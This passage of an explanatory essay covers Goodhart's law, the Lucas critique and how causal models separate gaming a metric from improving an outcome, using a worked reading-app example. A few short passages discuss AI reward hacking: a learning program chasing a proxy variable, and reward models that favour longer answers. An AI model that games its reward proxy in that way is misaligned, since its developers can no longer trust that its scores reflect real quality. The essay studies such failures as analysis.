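# Using causal models to keep metrics tied to the outcomes people care about

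## What is the proposal, and what does a causal model add to a metric?

Schools, hospitals, companies and governments judge much of their work by metrics that stand in for outcomes that are harder to observe. Test scores stand in for learning, clicks for satisfaction, and blood markers for survival. This works well enough until people try to improve the metric, because it can then change while the outcome stays the same. One proposed solution is to use a causal model to identify what affects the metric and what affects the outcome, and then to change only the things that affect both.

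A school experiment in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, shows the problem the defence is meant to solve. Around 1970, the schools there hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to how much each pupil's score on an achievement test rose. An outside evaluator then discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but most people who heard about it still thought it was a scandal.

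The test score in Texarkana was a metric, a measured quantity that someone uses to judge, reward or steer something. The children's learning was the outcome, which is what people care about and what the metric stands in for. (When the outcome is how well people's lives go, it is usually called welfare.) Drilling the answers was gaming, because it raised the metric without raising the outcome. Teaching a child to read would have been improvement, which means raising the metric in a way that also raises the outcome, but the contract paid the same for gaming as for improvement.

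### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Central banks ran into the same trouble with the money supply. In the early 1970s they wanted to control inflation, so they looked for something they could control more directly that moved with it. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England at the time, recalled in a note that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country picked the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income in cash terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

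Britain reformed its monetary management in 1971, freeing banks from direct limits on credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, describes the experience that followed as troublesome and at times unhappy. Banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and some borrowers apparently found it worthwhile to take out a loan and put the money straight back on deposit. Such a loan adds to the measured money supply even though nobody has bought anything.

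At the conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. He meant the line as a joke and based it on a few observations, not a theory. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's wording is narrower and better here because it describes what happens to a relationship between two quantities when someone tries to use it for control.

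Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had come to a similar view from cases like Texarkana. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law, which holds that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that indicator becomes, and the more likely its use is to damage the social processes that people wanted to track with it. The claim about social processes goes further than anything in Goodhart. For example, American police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes they had solved, took part in bargains that gave a burglar a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. This raised the rate but damaged both the statistics and justice, since some of the confessions were probably false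 and the men who confessed to the most burglaries got the lightest sentences.

Neither law explains why the relationship should break. Robert Lucas gave a reason, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in these models summarise how households and firms respond to their situation, which includes the policy in force. When the policy changes, their best response changes, so the equations change too. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters very well and still be useless for predicting what a new policy would do.

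The Phillips curve, the tendency of output to run high and unemployment low when inflation is high, was one of his examples. In Lucas's version a seller sees the price of his own goods go up and cannot tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising together. He produces more only so far as the rise is a surprise. Across the whole economy this gives:

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

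If, for illustration, b = 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, then output is 1 per cent above trend in a year when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent. Plotting output against inflation over many such years would give a clean line, which would seem to show that two extra points of inflation permanently raise output by 1 per cent. A government that acts on this and holds inflation at 4 per cent gets the extra output only until sellers come to expect 4 per cent. The bracket is then zero and output is back on trend, with inflation twice as high as before. The line summarised the old data correctly, but it stopped holding once the government used it to set policy.

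Goodhart thought his law contained the core of this critique and covered slightly more, because authorities that set themselves a target may also change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, so they can claim success.

The proposal for metrics builds on Lucas's remedy. He wanted economists to describe a policy as a rule and to estimate how people's behaviour varies with the rule. In his notation, the statistician has to estimate a function θ(λ), where θ stands for the behavioural parameters and λ describes the policy. For example, Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that is usually absent for about five years and then available for about one. By his rough calculation, it would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as strongly as an earlier analysis implied, because that analysis treated the credit as permanent and firms have reason to invest before a temporary credit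 lapses. The remedy requires that people know and understand the new rule, since otherwise their response can't be predicted. The proposal for metrics keeps the main idea, which is to look for relationships that still hold when someone acts on them, and to model how the others change.

### Seeing a high metric and making it high

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of risks from artificial intelligence, states that a positive correlation between a metric and an outcome under ordinary conditions does not establish that the policy with the highest metric also has the best outcome. It adds that not every metric is harmful, and that pushing a metric harder does not always make things worse. The useful question is therefore how much the outcome changes when someone raises the metric, and a correlation is not enough to answer it. A small invented example shows why.

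A reading app for children records minutes read, M. The people who run it care about how well the children understand what they read some months later, W. Children differ in motivation, U, which the app does not record. Two equations describe the situation:

M = U + E

W = 0.2M + 0.8U + N

E stands for everything else that affects reading time, such as free evenings or a broken tablet, and N stands for everything else that affects comprehension. Each quantity is measured as a difference from its average, in some convenient unit. U and E each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and U, E and N are independent of one another.

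These equations form a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable, specifying what determines it and so what changes when someone alters it. Unlike the equations of school algebra, they have a direction. Rewriting the first one as U = M − E is valid algebra but wrong as a causal claim, because making a child read for longer does not make the child more motivated. A drawing of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so here arrows run from motivation to minutes, from motivation to comprehension and from minutes to comprehension. Motivation is a confounder, a common cause of the metric and the outcome, so the two would move together even if reading did nothing for comprehension.

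An analyst with the app's records would probably begin with a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts W from M. The slope of that line is the covariance of M and W (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of M. The variance of M comes first:

Var(M) = Var(U) + Var(E) = 1 + 1 = 2

For the covariance, substitute the equation for W. The noise N drops out because it has no connection with M, and Cov(M, U) equals 1 because motivation is the only thing that M and U share:

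Cov(M, W) = 0.2 × Var(M) + 0.8 × Cov(M, U) = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

The slope is therefore 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. A child who reads one unit more than another scores 0.6 higher in comprehension on average.

Now suppose that the app sends reminders that make every child read one unit more, whatever the child's motivation. This is an intervention, because it sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. In the model, an intervention on M replaces the equation for M with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(M = m) to distinguish this from observing that M equals m. Among children observed to have M = m, the average W is 0.6m. Under do(M = m), the second equation becomes W = 0.2m + 0.8U + N, and since the average of U is still zero, the average W is 0.2m. One more unit of reading therefore raises comprehension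 by 0.2, a third of what one would expect from the regression.

The other 0.4 comes from motivation. A child whose minutes are one unit above average has, on average, half a unit more motivation, because motivation accounts for half of the variance in minutes and everything else accounts for the other half. At 0.8 per unit of motivation, that half unit contributes 0.4. Reminders add minutes without the extra motivation that used to come with them.

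The regression slope of 0.6 does not distinguish gaming from improvement. Suppose the app finds books that children enjoy so much that their motivation rises by one unit. Minutes rise by one unit, as with the reminders. Comprehension rises by 1.0, with 0.8 coming directly from motivation and 0.2 from the extra reading. The two programmes look identical on the app's dashboard, but the books raise comprehension five times as much as the reminders. The slope is the average of 1.0 and 0.2 because the two sources of extra minutes were equally important in the old records, but an intervention usually acts through only one of them.

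A teacher who wants to predict which children will understand a new text next term should still use the 0.6, because she is selecting among children and not changing anything. Manheim and Garrabrant divide metric failures into four kinds, based partly on whether someone is selecting or intervening. Their simplest example of intervention is a teacher who alters grades, which raises the grades without changing how much students have learned and makes the grades a less accurate measure of learning.

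If the app's analyst ran the regression again after the reminders, the slope would not reveal the error. Every child now has one more unit of M and 0.2 more of W, so all the points have shifted sideways and slightly up, and the best line through them still has a slope of 0.6. But the line is lower, so at any given number of minutes, comprehension is 0.4 less than the old line predicted. This is an example of Lucas's point, because the policy changed a parameter that the forecast had treated as fixed. Somebody who checked only whether minutes and comprehension still correlate would miss the change.

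The original records cannot settle the matter either. The table gives three possible equations for comprehension, each combined with the same equation for minutes.

| What determines comprehension | Regression slope of W on M | Effect on W of raising M by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation only: W = 1.2U + noise | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both: W = 0.2M + 0.8U + noise | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Minutes only: W = 0.6M + noise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

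If all the distributions are bell-shaped and each model has a suitable amount of noise, the three models produce exactly the same data on minutes and comprehension. Studying more children or fitting a more sophisticated curve would therefore not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst needs another kind of information, such as a measure of motivation or an experiment.

### Thermometers and levers

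Minutes read are an upstream metric in this example, because they measure a cause of the outcome. A test score is usually a downstream metric, because it measures an effect of the outcome, since children who understand more answer more questions correctly. Downstream metrics are useful for measuring the outcome, while upstream metrics are useful for changing it but may measure it poorly. For example, a thermometer shows a room's temperature because the temperature affects the thermometer, and for the same reason, heating the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Turning up a heater does warm the room, but the heater's setting is a poor measure of the temperature when the windows are open.

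Suppose that the app adds a quiz, with a score Q that depends on comprehension and on familiarity with the quiz questions, F:

Q = W + F

If children rarely see the questions in advance, F hardly varies and Q tracks W closely, far better than minutes do. But setting Q directly has no effect on comprehension, because do(Q = q) removes the equation for Q and leaves the equation for W, which doesn't contain Q, unchanged. The quiz score can rise because comprehension rises or because F rises, and the Texarkana contractors raised F.

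Some metrics fall between the two. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Asking a question can help a student learn, so the count is partly a lever. But much of the original correlation presumably came from curious students, who ask more and also learn more. The incentive leads students to ask more questions without making them more curious, and the extra questions may waste everyone's time. Citations of academic papers raise a similar difficulty. Manheim argues that thinking through why important work attracts citations shows that the effect of promoting citations alone is unclear.

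Manheim concludes from cases like these that rewarding metrics that do not cause the goal will lead people to pursue the metric in ways that may not serve the goal. But a ban on rewarding downstream metrics would be too strict. An exam with new questions every year is downstream of learning, and rewarding it can work tolerably well because learning the subject is the easiest way for most students to pass. Whether such a reward works depends on what else affects the metric and how easily people can influence those other causes. Upstream metrics can also fall short. The reminders in the example worked on a true cause of comprehension but produced only a third of the expected gain.

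### The procedure

The proposal is that whoever runs a metric should find out how it is causally related to the outcome before optimising anything. Manheim comes close to this when he writes that designers need to understand how the measured quantity relates to or affects the goal. He adds a separate duty to keep participants from manipulating the metric. The steps below apply the procedure to the reading app.

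1. Name the outcome. "Better readers" is too vague to estimate anything with. "Understanding of an unfamiliar text six months from now" will do. This step can fail before any statistics begin, because the people in charge may want different things. Manheim's example is education, where the goals may include fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity, life satisfaction and informed citizenship, and some of these conflict. A causal model can show what a policy would do to each of them. It cannot choose among them.

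2. Draw the candidate causal graph, with an arrow wherever one variable may affect another. The missing arrows deserve the most attention, since each one is a claim that there is no effect. The graph for the app has no arrow from comprehension back to minutes, yet children who understand what they read may well read more because of it. It also assumes that nothing except motivation affects both minutes and comprehension. A parent who reads with the child every evening would break that assumption. The word "candidate" is there because several graphs may fit the same records, as the three rows of the table did.

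3. Estimate the links. If the app could measure motivation, comparing children with equal motivation would recover the 0.2. Where it cannot, it can assign reminders at random, or look for an instrument, something that shifts reading time and has no other connection with comprehension.

4. Optimise what has an effect, and in proportion to the effect. Reminders buy 0.2 of comprehension for each unit of minutes, and better-chosen books buy 1.0 for each unit of motivation. The books are the better investment unless a unit of motivation costs more than five times as much as a unit of minutes. A team that looked only at minutes would choose whichever was cheaper per minute, and that would very likely be the reminders.

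5. Check the outcome again, by measuring comprehension itself after the change and comparing the gain with the prediction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* makes the same demand in general terms: a metric needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions that it will guide.

Lucas's argument is a reason to require the last step even after the causal effect has been estimated. The estimate describes behaviour under a particular rule, so it can change when the rule does. The figure of 0.2 is the effect of an extra unit of reading on children who are, for the most part, actually reading. If the app starts to give prizes for minutes, some children will skim and others will leave the tablet open, and a recorded minute will no longer be the same thing as the minute that the experiment studied.

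## Which metric failures can causal knowledge prevent?

Metrics can fail even when nobody has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Prizes for reading minutes, for example, would spoil even a correctly estimated effect. Manheim and Garrabrant list four kinds of failure, which cover several of these other reasons. In a regressional failure, choosing whatever scores highest also favours errors that happened to raise the score. In an extremal failure, pursuing high scores leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship between metric and outcome no longer holds. In a causal failure, the person in charge of the metric changes the system in a way that breaks the relationship. In an adversarial failure, somebody with other aims breaks it. Real cases often mix these kinds, but a causal model helps much more with some than with others.

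### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose that a school picks pupils for an advanced class by a test score M. The score equals the pupil's understanding W plus an independent error N, which covers lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep and so on:

M = W + N

W and N both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To estimate the understanding of a pupil who scores 3, the school needs the slope of the regression of W on M:

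Cov(M, W) = Var(W) = 1

Var(M) = Var(W) + Var(N) = 2

expected W = (1 / 2) × 3 = 1.5

The other 1.5 is luck. Nobody has cheated or interfered with the test. A score of 3 is rare and usually takes both an able pupil and good luck.

The school's causal model is correct here, since the equation describes exactly how scores arise. The school can use it to forecast 1.5 instead of 3 and avoid disappointment. But the model cannot raise the pupils' understanding from 1.5 to 3, and it doesn't change the choice of pupils, because those with higher scores still have higher expected understanding. The top 1 per cent by score average about 1.9 on understanding. If the school could select on understanding directly, the top 1 per cent would average about 2.7. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of failure is unavoidable with any inexact metric. Better measurement does reduce it. Averaging four tests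 with independent errors would raise the 1.9 to about 2.4.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to beat and that one can "just use Bayes". This means combining each score with what one knows about its reliability, which helps when some scores are more reliable than others. A pupil who averages 2.5 over four tests has an expected understanding of 2.5 / 1.25 = 2.0, higher than the 1.5 expected of the pupil who scored 3 on a single test. The school now makes a better choice, but the average understanding of the pupils it chooses will still be lower than their average score.

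### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are a mild case, because very large ones almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the equation above but varies the distribution of the error, and studies what happens as selection becomes stricter. In a small invented example of the mechanism, half the options have an outcome of 1 and half have an outcome of 0. The metric is the outcome plus an error, and only options above a cut-off pass. The table shows the share of passing options that have an outcome of 1, for three kinds of error.

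| Cut-off | Normal error (variance 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

To pass the cut-off, a good option needs an error one unit smaller than a bad option does. With exponential errors, this makes the good option about 2.7 times as likely to pass, however high the cut-off, so the mix of good and bad options that pass stays the same. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 10, a good option passes with probability 1/729 and a bad one with probability 1/1,000. At much higher cut-offs, the two are almost equally likely to pass, so selection does almost no better than picking at random.

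El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that, for an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponentially distributed errors give the weak law and power-law errors give the strong one. The effect of optimisation depends on how the outcome's tail compares with the error's. When the outcome's tail is sufficiently heavier, the highest scores come from options that really are exceptional, and the metric works very well.

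They also derive a strict rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If metric and outcome correlate at 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply to bad cases, not to all cases. With normally distributed errors, stricter selection keeps helping. In one of their examples, where the outcome and the error both followed power laws, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

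The results so far assume that the error is independent of the outcome. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post with a similar proof, found this assumption implausible, because the usual worry about a metric is that it behaves differently in different conditions. Without independence, the expected outcome can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome. The error has a thicker tail where the outcome is bad, which checking the metric for bias and spread would not reveal.

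*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to AI training, where the objective is at best a stand-in for the true goal. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation goes from useless to harmful.

Unlike a causal graph, a full structural causal model contains information about tails, because it specifies the distribution of every noise term. Anyone who knew the values in the power-law column above would set the cut-off near 2. But estimating a tail takes many observations of extreme errors, which are scarce in ordinary records.

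### Beyond the observed range

Taller people tend to be better at basketball. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout who searched widely enough and recruited on height alone would end up with someone like him. This failure would happen even if the scout measured every height accurately.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an extremal failure can happen. In the first, the designer fits a relationship that is too simple, so it is nearly right for the observed data but badly wrong elsewhere. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for.

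The reading app from the previous section can illustrate the first route. Suppose that raising every child's reading time by m units changes average comprehension by

0.2m − 0.02m²

perhaps because very long sessions eat into sleep. For changes of up to one unit, the squared term never exceeds 0.02, and a straight line with a slope of 0.2 fits well. The line predicts that ten extra units will raise comprehension by 2.0. The true gain from ten units is zero, and the best policy is five units, for a gain of 0.5. Yet the arrow from minutes to comprehension is correct, and a randomised trial of one extra unit would have found a healthy gain of 0.18.

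*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Knowing that the metric affects the outcome isn't enough to prevent extremal failure. The designer also needs to know the shape of the effect over the whole range into which the metric will be pushed, or else has to stop pushing the metric where the evidence ends.

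### Acting on the system

Manheim and Garrabrant use the word "causal" only for failures in which the person in charge intervenes. They describe three cases, which differ in what that person changes.

Intervening on a shared cause of a metric and an outcome can raise both while removing the correlation between them. Suppose the outcome is W = X + A and the metric is M = X + B, where X is the shared cause and X, A and B are independent with variance 1. The correlation between M and W is 0.5. If somebody sets X to the same high value for everyone, both M and W rise, but their correlation drops to zero because only A and B still vary. For example, after a teacher trains pupils in test-taking generally, scores on one test become less useful for predicting scores on another. The intervention may well have been a good one, but the metric no longer shows who is doing well, so anyone who keeps selecting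 on it is selecting on differences unrelated to the outcome. A designer with a correct causal model can predict this and see that a new metric is needed.

An intermediate variable lies on the path from the outcome to the metric. For example, an infection causes fever, which raises a thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers fever will improve the reading without treating the infection. A correct causal graph prevents this failure because it has no arrow from fever back to infection.

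The last case is intervening on the metric itself, such as by altering grades. This need not involve dishonesty. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a program that learns by trial and error and can influence a variable that predicts its goal but does not reliably cause it. The program may then pursue the variable and do worse at the goal. A correct causal model would let it separate the effects of its own actions from whatever made the variable a good predictor.

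The graph also shows whether changing a metric could change the outcome. An upstream metric is called a parent of the outcome, and a downstream metric is called a child. A sibling shares a cause with the outcome, but neither affects the other. A hiring test is a sibling of job performance because skill drives both, and its scores predict performance until the questions leak. Other metrics have no causal connection with the outcome. The number of pirates has fallen over the past two centuries while the world has warmed, but adding pirates would not lower the temperature. A correct graph rules out adding pirates or leaking test questions as ways to improve the outcome. It helps less with parents, because it doesn't show the shape of their effects. Money contributes to happiness, but someone who pursues only money will eventually lose free time and friendships, and how soon that happens depends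 on that shape.

These structures also matter when a machine-learning model learns to optimise a metric from data. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, study models that learn from input variables in settings with a true goal, a proxy metric and sometimes hidden variables. They distinguish ordinary confounding, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. They conclude that ignoring the causal structure during learning leads to misalignment between the metric and the goal. This supports drawing the causal graph before training, but it does not imply that the graph is sufficient to prevent misalignment.

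### Other people's aims

An adversary can exploit a metric without changing the causal structure. Suppose a supplier offers the reading app a shortlist of books, and the app buys those that earn the most minutes. Minutes depend on how much a book teaches and how many cliffhangers it has. The supplier cares only about its profit margin, which is unrelated to either. In the simplest version, each book has many or few cliffhangers and a high or low margin, and the supplier shortlists only high-margin books with many cliffhangers and low-margin books with few. Picking the books with the most minutes favours those with many cliffhangers, so the app tends to buy high-margin books.

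This follows Manheim and Garrabrant's model of what they call Campbell's law, in which an agent selects first, knowing how the person in charge will select later. The app's equation for minutes is still correct for every book, but the app wrongly treats the shortlist as an ordinary sample of books.

Their other main case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the reward leads people to find and change a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. Cobra farms were missing from the original graph because nobody had a reason to run one before the reward. A causal model can cover such responses only if its author thinks of them in advance.

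### Is every failure a causal mistake?

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a much stronger claim, developed at the research group Convergence Analysis, that all such failures come from misunderstanding the causal relations between the intervention, the outcome and the metric. The argument is that someone who knew everything relevant about how each possible intervention affects the outcome, and how the outcome affects the metric, could work out which intervention has the best expected result. A failure must therefore come from ignorance or too little computing power.

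Mateusz classifies mistakes by the part of the causal model they affect. One part is the structure, which consists of the variables and arrows. For example, researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques in the brain help cause Alzheimer's disease, and developed drugs to remove them. If the plaques are only a symptom, a model with an arrow from plaques to the disease is wrong, and removing the plaques will not necessarily help the patient.

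A functional error is a mistake in the equation that turns causes into effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one in a recommender system, where a user's stated taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The metric used to choose the system has equations of the right form and the right underlying taste, but it assumes that the taste is ten times as resistant to drift as it really is. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting with the best metric value scored only 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best setting available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that one wrong coefficient can make a metric fail badly even when every arrow in the causal model is right.

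Randomness means the distribution of the noise terms. A planner who assumes accident severity has a thin tail will prepare badly for the worst accidents. Mateusz adds that a mistake about additive noise is relatively mild, because it does not change which intervention is best.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Mateusz lists the old belief that a little alcohol is healthier than none as a functional error. That belief weakened once researchers allowed for the many abstainers with a history of alcohol abuse. But past abuse is a cause of both abstinence and poor health, so the error looks structural.

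A model can also go wrong at different times. If the reading app takes the effect of minutes to be 0.6 when it is 0.2, that is a learning failure, because the model was wrong from the start. If 0.2 was correct last year but a new school timetable has changed the effect, that is a transfer failure. If 0.2 was correct until the app's new prizes changed the effect, that is a failure of non-interference, because the designer's own action made the model wrong. Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, no intervention on a variable can change a correct causal diagram, so when one seems to, the diagram has left something out.

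Manheim and Garrabrant appear to contradict this, but they define failure differently. They write that a causal failure can occur without uncertainty or incorrect understanding. In their example, a builder uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, and the windmills then slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Suppose the builder foresaw this, allowed for it and built exactly as many windmills as were worth building. This still counts as a failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because the old relationship has broken down. Mateusz's definition requires that the outcome fall short of expectations and that, on learning this, we see that we should have intervened differently. The builder expected the slower wind and would do the same again, so by that definition nothing has failed.

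The two definitions also disagree about the pupil with a score of 3. A school that expects 1.5 and has no better candidate makes no mistake by choosing this pupil. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of Garrabrant's original list, argues that such irreducible error isn't really Goodhart's law, because the metric was always imperfect and gets no worse at high scores. Mateusz keeps regressional Goodhart as a category but explains it by a direct path from the intervention to the metric that bypasses the outcome. That explanation fits teaching to the test better than it fits the lucky pupil, because the school only selected the pupil and did nothing to change the score.

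So the disagreement is mostly about what words mean, including "causal". Manheim and Garrabrant use it for failures brought about by intervening rather than selecting. Mateusz uses it for everything in a structural causal model, including the shape of the noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it for a kind of selection. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model (a model trained on human judgements, whose scores are used to train another model) may learn to favour length, and selecting on its score can produce longer answers that are no better. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions this is not a causal failure, because nobody has intervened.

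In its broad sense, Mateusz's thesis is close to true by definition, because complete knowledge of a system includes knowledge of how it will fail. That knowledge is hard to get in practice. Garrabrant had suggested checking that a metric really causes the goal before intervening on it. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* replies that nobody can infer causal structure well, even from randomised trials, without testing every combination of factors. Ten on/off factors already give 1,024 combinations. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to learn the whole model, but it overstates the problem for a single, well-defined change, since one trial can estimate that change's average effect under the conditions of the trial.

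The table therefore assumes a more attainable model, one with the right arrows, and with the right effects and ordinary amounts of noise for the conditions the data came from.

| Failure | What a correct causal model does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a sibling, a disconnected metric or the metric itself in the hope of improving the outcome | Prevents it | Someone willing to act on the model |
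| Changing an intermediate variable between outcome and metric | Prevents it | The same |
| Setting a shared cause, so that the metric stops being informative | Only predicts it | A new metric |
| High scores that are partly luck | Only predicts it | More accurate measurement |
| Heavy-tailed error | Leaves it untouched | Knowledge of the tails, or less strict selection |
| Pushing the metric beyond the observed range | Leaves it untouched | Evidence from the new range, or an earlier stop |
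| The designer's own action altering something outside the model | Leaves it untouched | A wider model, and fresh checks of the outcome |
| Other people selecting or acting with the metric in mind | Leaves it untouched | A model of their aims and options |

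## How is the effect of a metric on an outcome estimated?

In the reading app, one more unit of minutes raises comprehension by 0.2, but the people who run the app can only increase minutes indirectly, such as by sending reminders. They can randomise who gets the reminders, but not how many minutes each child reads. This matters because actions that raise a metric equally can affect the outcome differently, as the reminders and the better books did. The table includes these two actions and a third, each of which raises recorded minutes by one unit.

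| Action | Effect on minutes, M | Effect on comprehension, W |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 1 | 0.2 |
| Better books, which also raise motivation | 1 | 1.0 |
| Pages that keep turning after the child has left | 1 | 0 |

A randomised trial of any one of these actions would correctly measure that action's effect. To estimate the effect of reading time from the trial, the analyst has to assume that the action changed comprehension only by changing how long the child read. This assumption holds for the reminders but not for the books, and the self-turning pages add minutes that nobody spent reading.

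One action can also move several metrics at once. In *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) describe a video service that wants to know how watching different kinds of video affects users' behaviour. Promoting funny videos will probably also change how many serious or short videos people watch, so a single experiment cannot separate the effects. Such an action is sometimes called a "fat hand" intervention because it touches several causes together.

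Estimating the effect of a metric is still useful. A team that knows the effect is 0.2 can use a week of data on minutes to predict how a new kind of reminder will change comprehension, instead of waiting six months for the results.

### Adjusting for confounders

If the app recorded motivation, U, the analyst could recover the 0.2 in W = 0.2M + 0.8U + N by comparing equally motivated children who read for different lengths of time, perhaps because some have more free evenings. To predict the average for all children, the analyst combines the groups:

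average W under do(M = m) = sum over u of (average W when M = m and U = u) × (share of all children with U = u)

The weights have to be shares of all children, because shares of only the children who read for m minutes would bring back the confounded slope of 0.6. In practice, a regression of W on both M and U makes the whole adjustment in one step.

This works only if the analyst has measured every confounder accurately. Peysakhovich and Eckles point out that an unobserved confounder can make the estimate too large or too small, or even give it the wrong sign, however much data there is. A rough measure of the confounder removes only part of the bias. Suppose the app asks children how much they like reading, and their answers equal their motivation plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Adjusting for the answers lowers the slope from 0.6 to about 0.47.

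Adjusting for more variables can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the app has no measure of motivation but records free evenings, and these account for the whole of E, the other cause of reading time. Since M = U + E, the analyst can replace U by M − E in the equation for comprehension:

W = 0.2M + 0.8(M − E) + N = 1.0M − 0.8E + N

A regression on minutes and free evenings therefore estimates the effect of minutes as 1.0, five times the true effect. Among children with equally free evenings, differences in reading time come only from motivation, so controlling for free evenings makes the confounding worse.

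The analyst should also avoid adjusting for anything that the metric changes. If reading improves comprehension by teaching new words, comparing children with equal vocabularies will hide that benefit. The right variables to adjust for therefore depend on the causal graph, and if the graph is wrong, the adjusted estimate may be wrong too.

### Reminders as an instrument

An experiment can recover the 0.2 without any measure of motivation. Suppose the app sends reminders to a random half of the children. The two halves are equally motivated on average, so any later difference between them comes from the reminders. The reminded half reads 0.5 units more and scores 0.1 higher on comprehension:

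effect of M on W = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

Statisticians call this a randomised encouragement design, because the app encourages reading but each child can ignore the reminder. The analyst must compare everyone who got a reminder with everyone who did not. Comparing the children who followed the reminder with those who ignored it would again mix the effect of motivation with the effect of reading.

The reminder is an instrument here. The analyst can check that it raised minutes, and random assignment ensures that it shares no cause with comprehension. But this experiment cannot confirm the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that reminders affect comprehension only through minutes.

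Suppose it is wrong. The reminder includes a tip, "try to retell yesterday's chapter", which raises comprehension by 0.05 on its own:

change in W = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15

estimated effect of M on W = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3

The estimate is now 50% larger than the true effect. The error would be much bigger if the reminder hardly changed reading time. If the reminder added only 0.1 units of reading time, the estimate with the same tip would be 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7.

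The 0.15 is still the right number for deciding whether to send these reminders. The 0.3 becomes harmful when the team uses it to predict something else, such as the effect of longer sessions without the tip.

Children may also differ in how much they gain from reading. The ratio then mainly reflects the gain for children whose reading time the reminders changed, and gives little information about those who were already reading every evening.

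The method extends to several metrics if there are several instruments. Suppose one reminder promotes fiction and another promotes non-fiction, but each has some effect on both:

| Reminder | Effect on fiction minutes | Effect on non-fiction minutes | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Non-fiction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 |

If a and b are the effects of a unit of fiction and a unit of non-fiction, then 0.4a + 0.1b = 0.07 and 0.1a + 0.4b = 0.13. The only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The analyst needs at least as many instruments as metrics, and the instruments must move the metrics in different proportions. With raw data, the usual procedure is two-stage least squares, which first predicts each metric from the instruments and then regresses the outcome on the predictions.

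### The front-door method

When the analyst has neither an experiment nor a measure of motivation, Judea Pearl's front-door method sometimes offers another way. It requires data on an intermediate step through which the metric affects the outcome. Suppose that reading improves comprehension entirely by teaching children new words, K, and that motivated children learn more words only because they read more:

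K = 0.5M + noise

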